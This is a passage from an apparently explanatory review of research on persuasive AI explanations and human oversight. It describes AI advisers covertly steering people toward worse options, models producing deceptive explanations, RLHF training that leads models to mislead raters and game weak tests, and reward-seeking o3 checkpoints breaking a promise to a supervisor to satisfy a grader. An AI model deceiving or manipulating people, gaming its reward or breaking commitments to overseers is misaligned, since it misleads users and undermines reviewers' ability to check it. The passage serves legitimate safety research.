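This makes the trial the closest any experiment has come so far to testing the worry about clear explanation. The GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 write-ups that Owen and Bye criticized left out facts about the experiments. The agent in Anthropic's trial gave qualified people honest arguments, which they understood well enough to repeat. A coin flip still determined most of the analysis, and better proofreading or a stricter ban on false statements would have changed very little.

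KIberblick compares the agent's role to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or suggestion to pull later judgments toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1974. The comparison fits because the agent made the first suggestion in a high share of decisions. Unlike a bare number, the agent's suggestion came with reasons that the analyst could later use to defend it.

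The trial's design does not show how much each of those reasons contributed. Every agent argued for its side, so no participants saw a preference without an explanation, and none saw a less clear version of the same argument. The agent also did much of the practical work, so accepting its choice was often the easiest way to continue. Clear arguments, trust in the agent and convenience could each account for part of the 72 points.

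### Fewer errors, and more uniform choices

The agent also seems to have made the analyses better in ways that are easier to check. Of the 11 people who worked without AI, six (55%) produced an analysis with serious flaws in its method or code, and the median time was 90 minutes. With the agent, 6% of analyses had such flaws and the median time was 65 minutes. The comparison was not randomized. The group without AI was small, and its members had chosen to work that way, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Still, the gap is large, and it would be strange if a strong coding model did not prevent some coding errors.

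An organization that counted only errors would therefore conclude that its analyses had become more reliable, even though the people signing them had stopped making many of the choices that determined the result. This can happen because a coding error has a correct fix, but there is no right answer when choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks in alignment research that also have no right answer.

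An agent can favor particular options even without instructions to take sides. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it to favor any option, it chose the same set of five options in 91% of runs. Two options for each of five decisions allow 32 different sets, so an agent choosing at random would produce any particular one about 3% of the time. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern. The study first measured what AI agents believed about several topics, then had them analyze identical numbers under different descriptions. In all three domains tested, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the description made that conclusion fit their earlier beliefs and least often when the description made it contradict them.

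Shared preferences can make separate analyses look more independent than they are. Suppose several teams use the same model, its preferences never vary, and each team follows them in 86% of decisions, independently for each decision. A team then makes all four of the model's preferred choices with probability 0.86⁴, or about 55%. If teams chose at random, any particular set of four choices would come up about 6% of the time. If most of ten teams used the same method, a reader might reasonably take this for expert consensus, even though the agreement came from the model they shared.

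Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that this could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews, 凤凰网 reports. Alignment researchers face similar choices, such as whether to judge a model by its average or its worst behavior, and how far a good score on an honesty test applies outside the test. If the researchers in the TASTE study had all used the same agent, they might have agreed more often without learning more about which proposals would work.

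### What the trial could not test

Neither option was wrong in any of the decisions, so the trial has no ground truth from which to calculate d′ or c. It shows that experts readily adopt an agent's position, but not whether they would adopt a bad one. The agent was instructed to give way when the data clearly contradicted it, which was meant to keep bad advice out. When two options are equally defensible, analysts can arguably be right to take the suggested one, since this saves time and does little harm, but four such decisions in a row can determine the recommendation.

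The trial used a single task with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. A researcher who has spent years on one question in alignment will have firmer opinions and may ask for alternatives more often. An agent might also argue less persistently for its usual choices when it hasn't been told to advocate them, so 86% may be too high an estimate for everyday use.

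The researchers registered their analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, but only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration stops researchers from picking the analysis that gives the most impressive result, and registering late weakens that protection. A 72-point effect would probably survive any reasonable choice of analysis. The smaller effects on the recommendation depend more on such choices, and the researchers reported them as not significant.

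Other experiments have tested the effects of bad advice. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave anonymized cases to 225 physicians. The cases came from the physicians' specialty, neurocritical care, which is the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician worked with the same model under two conditions, without knowing it. The model guided them toward the correct decision in one condition and toward a harmful one in the other. A consensus of experts defined both decisions.

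The physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the first version and 49% with the second. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and physicians with more clinical experience did not clearly do better. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the study suspected that they were being systematically steered.

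So experts can accept serious errors in their own field. But the model in that experiment was trying to cause such errors, while the agent in Anthropic's trial was honest and never had to defend a bad option. Neither experiment tested a third case that alignment researchers also have to worry about, in which an agent argues honestly and persuasively for a proposal it wrongly believes to be sound.

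### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied members of the public instead of experts. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in September 2026 under a new title, "Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice". The 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations. Some chose what to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best.

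Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden aim of moving participants toward a worse option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics. All three used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had some information about the participant's personality.

The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that participants preferred the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Multiplying the odds by five would raise a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to a 56% chance (odds of 5 to 4). In the experiment, the probability rose by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

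Most participants still called these advisers helpful. In the purchasing situations, 86.8% said this of the adviser with only a hidden aim and 78.9% of the one with added tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The pattern was similar for emotional problems. Asking users whether an AI system helped them is therefore a poor way to learn whether it worked in their interest. In a safety review, a researcher's satisfaction with an agent's explanation would be similarly weak evidence that it had improved her judgment.

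Giving the adviser tactics did not reliably increase the effect, though it may have made its hidden aim easier to notice. Among participants who discussed purchases, 28.9% of those whose adviser had tactics mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim and none of those with the neutral adviser. A search for obvious manipulation could therefore miss much of the influence.

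The most important difference from Anthropic's trial is that the advisers in Sabour and colleagues' experiment worked against users, pushing them toward options the researchers had designed to be worse. That fits the definition of manipulation, while the agent in Anthropic's trial argued honestly for a reasonable choice. Sabour and colleagues' participants also had nothing at stake, since they only reported their preferences in hypothetical situations. In both studies, though, the direction of the advice mattered a great deal, and most people had a favorable or neutral impression of its source.

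### Asking first, or arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. They also suggest making decision points visible during the work, so that the analyst notices she has a choice. They recommend that organizations choose in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them, because a signature on a recommendation is now weaker evidence that someone judged it independently. They did not test these changes in the trial.

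If the agent asks for the expert's view and records it before giving its own, anyone can later see how often she changed her mind and in which direction. Asking first may not protect her judgment, though, since analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. An agent that only asks for her opinion and then argues against it might change her mind about as often.

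The agent might also make the opposite mistake and flatter the opinion it has just heard. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports a somewhat reassuring experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The AI model used flattering language and offered more considerations in favor of the user's initial leaning, but its advice still moved people away from that leaning on average. More sycophantic advice moved them less. However, a change of mind is not necessarily an improvement, since people in Anthropic's trial changed their minds to match the agent's random preferences.

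Presenting both sides addresses the cause more directly, because the agent influenced the analysts by leaving one side out. Researchers have studied two-sided argument mainly in debates between AI systems. With a single agent, the success of this approach depends largely on whether the agent argues equally well for the option it would not have chosen.

A simple warning is probably not enough. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a writing assistant that made biased suggestions. Their opinions moved toward the assistant's position even when researchers had warned them about the bias. The participants gave opinions on social issues, so experts with a technical task might make better use of a warning, but relying on that would be risky.

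Turner would instruct the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, he also wants to know how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. For the farming cooperative, an agent could check this by running all 16 combinations of the four analytical choices. If 15 of them put the effect above the board's threshold, it hardly matters who chose the method. If the combinations split evenly, the board should know that its decision depends on what it wants to measure. This works when someone can list the options and calculate a result for each, which is often possible in statistics. It is much harder when the choice is whether to treat a laboratory test as evidence of how a model will behave after release.

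## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes

Neither option in Anthropic's trial was wrong, so the analysts had no errors to catch. Other researchers give people problems with known answers and advice from an AI system that gets some of them wrong. They can then see whether an explanation helps people reject the wrong answers or only makes them more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends.

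Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used two kinds of problem. In RAVEN puzzles, participants saw a grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose the panel that completed it from eight candidates. In problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, they reasoned about short written arguments and chose from four answers.

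In the main puzzle experiment, participants saw an AI system's answers to ten puzzles, six right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer, or the probability the AI gave to each choice. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers for which participants still chose the right one. Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities.

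In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, participants did better with the AI's explanations. Those who read explanations by ChatGPT-5 answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers, 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities and 55.5% for those who read explanations by human experts. ChatGPT-5 alone scored 60%. To reach 72.5%, the participants who read its explanations must have corrected at least 31% of its wrong answers, even if they accepted every right one.

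### How the claim changed

In the first version of their paper, "The Persuasion Paradox" (April 2026), Cohen and colleagues concluded that fluent explanations can make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and can sometimes make those decisions worse. The August revision has a new title without the word "paradox", and its main conclusion is that the best form of support depends on the task.

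The revised paper also reports that the differences in error recovery on the puzzles were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the type of support had no effect, differences this large would occur by chance about one time in 18. The groups were small. The probability group had 20 people, so its 37.5% was 30 of 80 answers. In a group that size, 16.2% would be 13 answers.

This comparison has another problem, which a larger sample would not fix. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities came from DCNet, and the researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The figures also aren't enough to calculate d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because a participant can reject the AI's wrong answer and then pick another wrong one. The 16.2% shows only that people accepted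 at most 83.8% of the wrong answers.

On the puzzles, written explanations did not make people more accurate than the AI's answer alone did, but on the LSAT questions they made people much more accurate. The evidence does not support the stronger finding that explanations make people worse at catching errors.

The advantage of probabilities also depends on the model. When DCNet was wrong, it often spread its probability over several choices, which gave participants a reason to think again. ChatGPT-5 usually gave its LSAT answers very high probabilities whether they were right or wrong, and these probabilities didn't help participants.

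The LSAT result needs a qualification, because the explanations covered every answer choice. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four choices and showed participants its unedited text. This resembles the remedy Herdağdelen and colleagues proposed, an agent that presents the case for each option. The expert explanations came from an earlier experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). For that experiment, the researchers took explanations of the right answers from a test preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong answer in the same tone, so a reader could find a competent case for any choice.

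*Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, gives another reason not to generalize from the 72.5%. In the experiment, 559 people solved ten LSAT-style problems with an AI's answer alone, with its full reasoning shown before the answer, or with a summary of the reasoning shown beside the answer. People who read the summaries did no better than those who saw only the answer. A summary of how the AI reached its answer may be less useful than a comment on every choice, but none of the experiments here compared the two.

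### Changing only how persuasive the explanation is

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, come closer to varying only persuasiveness. Their 320 participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only this prediction, and the rest also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers changed only the final instruction in the prompt and kept only the cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction every time. The explanations were similar in length and reading level, but the extremely persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

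None of the explanations detectably changed participants' accuracy, but they did change how often people followed the AI. The neutral explanation, which the model had not been asked to make persuasive, had the clearest effect and was at least as good at winning agreement as one written to persuade. Reliance seemed to level off with the extreme version, perhaps because people found it overdone.

It may seem odd that people could follow a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. With two possible answers and an AI that is right 70% of the time,

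change in accuracy = 0.7 × (change in right advice followed) − 0.3 × (change in wrong advice followed).

Suppose an AI advises people on two-option decisions and is right 70% of the time. If people follow its right advice 3 percentage points more often and its wrong advice 7 points more often, their overall accuracy stays the same. Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

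*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. The AI was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in those cases and lowered it in the rest.

In these experiments the AI explained its own answers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, instead studied explanations written to defend a falsehood. Nearly 1,200 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

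In the preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an AI's wrong verdicts on headlines were more convincing when they came with explanations. A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a deceptive verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

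The claim in the title, that deceptive explanations beat honest ones, is weaker. Danry and colleagues compared how far ratings moved. If someone already rates a true headline 4, the rating can rise only one point when an honest explanation confirms the headline, but it can fall three when a deceptive one contradicts it. This may explain part of the difference. The preprint also mislabels one of its examples. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This error doesn't affect the results above, which concern headlines.

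Participants did resist deceptive explanations when the stated reason did not logically support the verdict, and they believed false headlines less in those cases. Readers can notice this gap from the text alone, but they need outside evidence to catch a false fact in a well-constructed argument. Scores on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably predict who would resist. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it.

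### The cost of checking

These results are easier to reconcile if people check an AI's answer only when they think it is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) proposed this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* to explain why earlier studies had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI answers. Their participants could solve a task themselves, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer without checking.

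When Vasconcelos and colleagues made the task harder, people used the AI's explanations more and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. They were also willing to give up money for an AI with more understandable explanations. The researchers conclude that overreliance, meaning accepting an AI's wrong answers, is partly a strategic choice.

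A simplified version of the account needs only a few quantities. Let B be the value of a correct answer, p the reader's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and q her chance of being right after she checks the explanation, which costs her k in effort. Checking is better than simply accepting when

(q − p) × B > k.

If redoing the whole task would make her just as accurate, checking is worthwhile only if it also takes less effort than redoing the task. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to her, she thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and checking would raise her accuracy to 80%. She should be willing to spend up to 20 cents' worth of effort on checking. If a confident tone convinces her that the AI is right 75% of the time, the limit falls to 5 cents. So persuasive writing can discourage checking even when the explanation is easy to check.

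The account fits Cohen and colleagues' two tasks reasonably well. A reader can check a written comment on a written argument by going back to the relevant sentence. To check a written description of a visual pattern, she has to turn the words back into shapes, which may take as much work as solving the puzzle herself. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, readers had almost nothing to check, because no explanation can show whether a particular student passed. The account fits Fernandes and colleagues' summaries less well, since they were also text about text but did not help.

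But these are interpretations made after the results were known, and the experiments differed in many ways besides how much effort checking took. Making checking easier also isn't enough, because an explanation can be quick to read and still leave out whatever would reveal the error, as GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up in Epoch AI's test did. In that case, q is no higher than p.

### An adviser that is always wrong

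People might also learn from experience which adviser to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant.

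In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, which they were unsure about, 95% accepted the answer of an AI that had always been right, and 61% accepted the answer of one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants didn't learn the correct answers, and the rates were 90% for the AI that had always been right and 89% for the one that had given four wrong answers in a row.

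*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found more learning than Jones and colleagues did. People complied less with a deceptive model as the questions went on, while their compliance with a truthful one held steady. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, which on the cost-benefit account would give participants less reason to check.

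Jones and colleagues also report how often people accepted right and wrong advice that contradicted their first answer. These rates let us calculate d′ and c, where a negative c means people tend to accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

| Adviser and participants | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation, unsure participants, feedback | 76% | 82% | −0.21 | −0.81 |
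| AI conversation, confident participants, no feedback | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| AI answer without reasons, confident participants, no feedback | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | 0.57 |
| AI conversation, confident participants, feedback | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human conversation, confident participants, feedback | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The second and third rows come from the same experiment and give the best evidence that argument can help. When the AI gave no reasons, confident participants mostly ignored it and could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Conversing with the AI made them far better at telling these apart, but it also raised their acceptance of wrong answers from 32% to 48%. The comparison is imperfect because each assistant in those rows was either always right or always wrong.

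Unsure participants did not get this benefit. The small negative d′ in the first row is within chance, and they accepted most of what the AI argued for, whether it was true or false. Across all four experiments, people who had been 50% confident in their first answer had fitted acceptance rates of 83% for right AI advice and 82% for wrong advice (d′ of about 0.04). At 90% confidence, the rates were 77% and 60% (d′ of about 0.49). People who partly understand a question can check an argument against what they know. But confidence is a poor sign of understanding, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-rated expertise did not protect people, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

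The AI won more agreement than human advisers did for right answers and much more for wrong ones. Its d′ was also lower, but its lead over human advisers was not significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. In the earlier experiments, people resisted wrong advice partly because the AI sometimes abandoned a false answer mid-conversation. Without those conversations, the overall advantage of true answers falls just short of significance (p = .053).

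Feedback helped people judge how reliable the AI was, rather than whether a particular argument was right. In the third experiment, the AI always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which participants had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. When participants had received feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times persuaded 21% of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the AI that had been right four times persuaded 38%. Similarly, a reviewer who has watched an AI system do well on problems with known answers could be persuaded when it first makes a mistake on a problem without a known answer.

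## Training on human approval: the 2024 study of misleading answers and its re-examination

In many of the experiments so far, researchers chose what the AI system would argue for. A model might also learn to persuade without being told to if its training rewards answers that people rate highly, as RLHF does.

### How approval can reward persuasion

Suppose a model answers a share q of its questions correctly, and that raters approve its correct answers with probability h and its wrong ones with probability f. Then

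approval = q × h + (1 − q) × f.

Training rewards any change that raises the approval rate. The model can become right more often, which raises q, or its wrong answers can become more convincing, which raises f. Suppose half the answers are correct, and hurried raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 57.5%. If the model becomes right 10 percentage points more often, approval rises by 2.5 points. If raters instead approve 55% of the wrong answers, it rises by 5 points. The second change may also be easier to learn when the questions are hard.

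The reward for accuracy is the gap between h and f, so it depends on how well raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. If they cannot tell them apart at all, h equals f and accuracy is not rewarded. In practice, a reward model trained to predict people's ratings does most of the scoring, and it may be even worse than people at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The 2024 experiment

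In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval leads models to mislead people, using what they described as a standard training process. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In one task, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages that average 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

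The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For APPS, they had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

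Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the QuALITY answers and 10 students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but raters approved more of their outputs.

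| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate, calculated on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs.

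The other two columns show roughly where the added approval went. A newly approved wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while a newly approved correct output raises approval and lowers the error rate. If accuracy stays the same, then

change in wrongly approved outputs = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2.

For the programs, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 14 percentage points of all answers, which accounts for the entire rise in approval. With the task-specific reward model, they rose by 10.8 points while overall approval rose by only 6, so raters must also have approved fewer correct answers than before. If raters accepted correct programs as often as they had before training, the higher false positive rate lowers d′, which measures their ability to tell right from wrong, by about 0.5 and c, which measures their reluctance to approve, by about 0.24.

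The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. These programs were more persuasive even though they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, raters could find the error in the original model's program by reading it. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they relied on their own simple tests, all of which it passed.

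Training changed the QuALITY arguments differently. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its claim. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fitted the claim and the argument was consistent. Readers normally take consistency as a sign of good reasoning, so this change removed one of their best clues that an answer was wrong.

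As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. However, these models' QuALITY explanations were generally unconvincing, and many raters said they were unsure. The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not train the models to explain their answers.

### What the re-examination found

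In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had tried to build on this work, published a critique of it titled *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They first reproduced the simulated part of the QuALITY result with the original code. They then noticed that their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

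The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before showing it to the model. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and in roughly 86 to 88% of cases it judged that the shortened one lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The model therefore had little chance of raising q in the formula, and raising it would hardly have affected the reward.

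The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would account for some of the lost readability.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one experiment, the QuALITY task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and its reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup.

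A further run kept the new model and prompts but withheld the information again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the passages mattered. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the critics count this run as free of reward hacking (the exploitation of a flawed reward). Their definition is narrower than the original study's concern, which was any rise in reward without a matching gain in accuracy. The run is also hard to reconcile with the critics' statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking, because accuracy did not decline in this run even though the information was still missing.

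The critics did not repeat the part with human raters, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are. If raters approved 70.2% of them, as in the original experiment, about 20% of all the model's answers would be both wrong and approved (28% × 70.2%), compared with 24% before training (51% × 46.7%). People would be misled slightly less often overall, even though each wrong answer would be much harder to catch.

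### The original authors' reply

The original authors answered that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters with little time can't check long articles. They noted that in earlier experiments with QuALITY the judges hadn't seen the whole passage either, that common training software also shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They still called the result unintended because they had never instructed a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

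The reply is more convincing about intention than about realism. The freelancers in the study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to stand in for. Judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The Llama 2 model could have processed more than eight times as much text as the code allowed. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but a reader of the main text would take the results as evidence about ordinary, competent training, which the question-answering results are not.

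### What is left of the result

Nobody disputes that the human raters approved more wrong outputs from the trained models. The programming result is also less in doubt than the QuALITY result. The critics did not rerun the programming experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if its problems explained most of the effect. The experiment did use a deliberately weak reward based on two easy tests, which happened to resemble the raters' own checks, so a model that learned to get programs past the tests also got them past the raters.

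Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly rewards misleading people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems that developers optimized on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers use paid raters and a sound training process. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter, Fluri and colleagues extend this caution to many other studies of misaligned models, which they say need stronger evidence before critical safety decisions can rest on them.

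The original and corrected QuALITY runs suggest that access to evidence matters a great deal. Training did not make the model accurate when neither it nor the reward model had the passage, but accuracy rose by 23 points when both had it. Neither team tested a combination that may be common in alignment research, in which the AI author has the relevant information and its judge can't check it. An author that knows the right answer might give it, since the truth is often the easiest thing to defend. But the reward would do little to discourage a false answer that sounded better.

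### Ratings from real users

The critics think the incentive has already done harm through user feedback, and a later study looks at such feedback directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might be losing touch with reality or handing over personal judgments and decisions. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential to distort a user's beliefs.

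The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, collected from late 2024 to late 2025, to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. People marked the AI down for harm they had noticed, but someone who has come to believe something false usually doesn't realize it.

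This pattern fits the incentive, but it does not prove that misleading answers cause higher ratings. Only some users gave ratings, and they rated whole conversations. Someone looking for confirmation of a theory may give a high rating to any assistant that discusses it. The data also don't show how the same person would have rated a more skeptical reply. In the larger sample, the assistant most often distorted users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought, and outright invention was rare.

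Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass the incentive on. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out harmful responses of this kind and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the responses that scored highest under a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. This one had been trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses. Selecting from a larger number of responses did not change the harmful share much. The classifier that labeled the responses was noisy, and the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than measured. This evidence suggests that the preference model neither reproduced the bias in users' raw ratings nor corrected the problem.

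### Models that aim at the grader

A model can score well without any notion that it is being scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that do have this notion. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

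The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. A capable model might recognize a test if a prompt stated the grader's preference, so they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

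Both copies then attempted a programming task that they could finish only by using a certain editing tool. To get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run, without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

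Similar experiments with harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code, support the same conclusion. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably.

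The grader in this work was an automated program for scoring code, not a human reader, so the results give no d′ or c. They still matter for explanations, because a reward-seeking model would have reason to write clearly if it believed its grader checked every step, and persuasively if it believed the grader went by general impressions. Clear explanations under testing would therefore not show how the same model writes for a reader it considers less careful.

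### Accident, reward-seeking and intent to deceive

The word "mislead" in the title of Wen and colleagues' paper describes an effect on readers. The experiment does not show that the models knew their answers were wrong, and on QuALITY they had usually seen too little of the passage to determine the right answer. Training could have produced the effect by accident, because it reinforced whichever arguments scored well. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. That model may have had no internal sign of deceit, though a failed probe is weak evidence of that.

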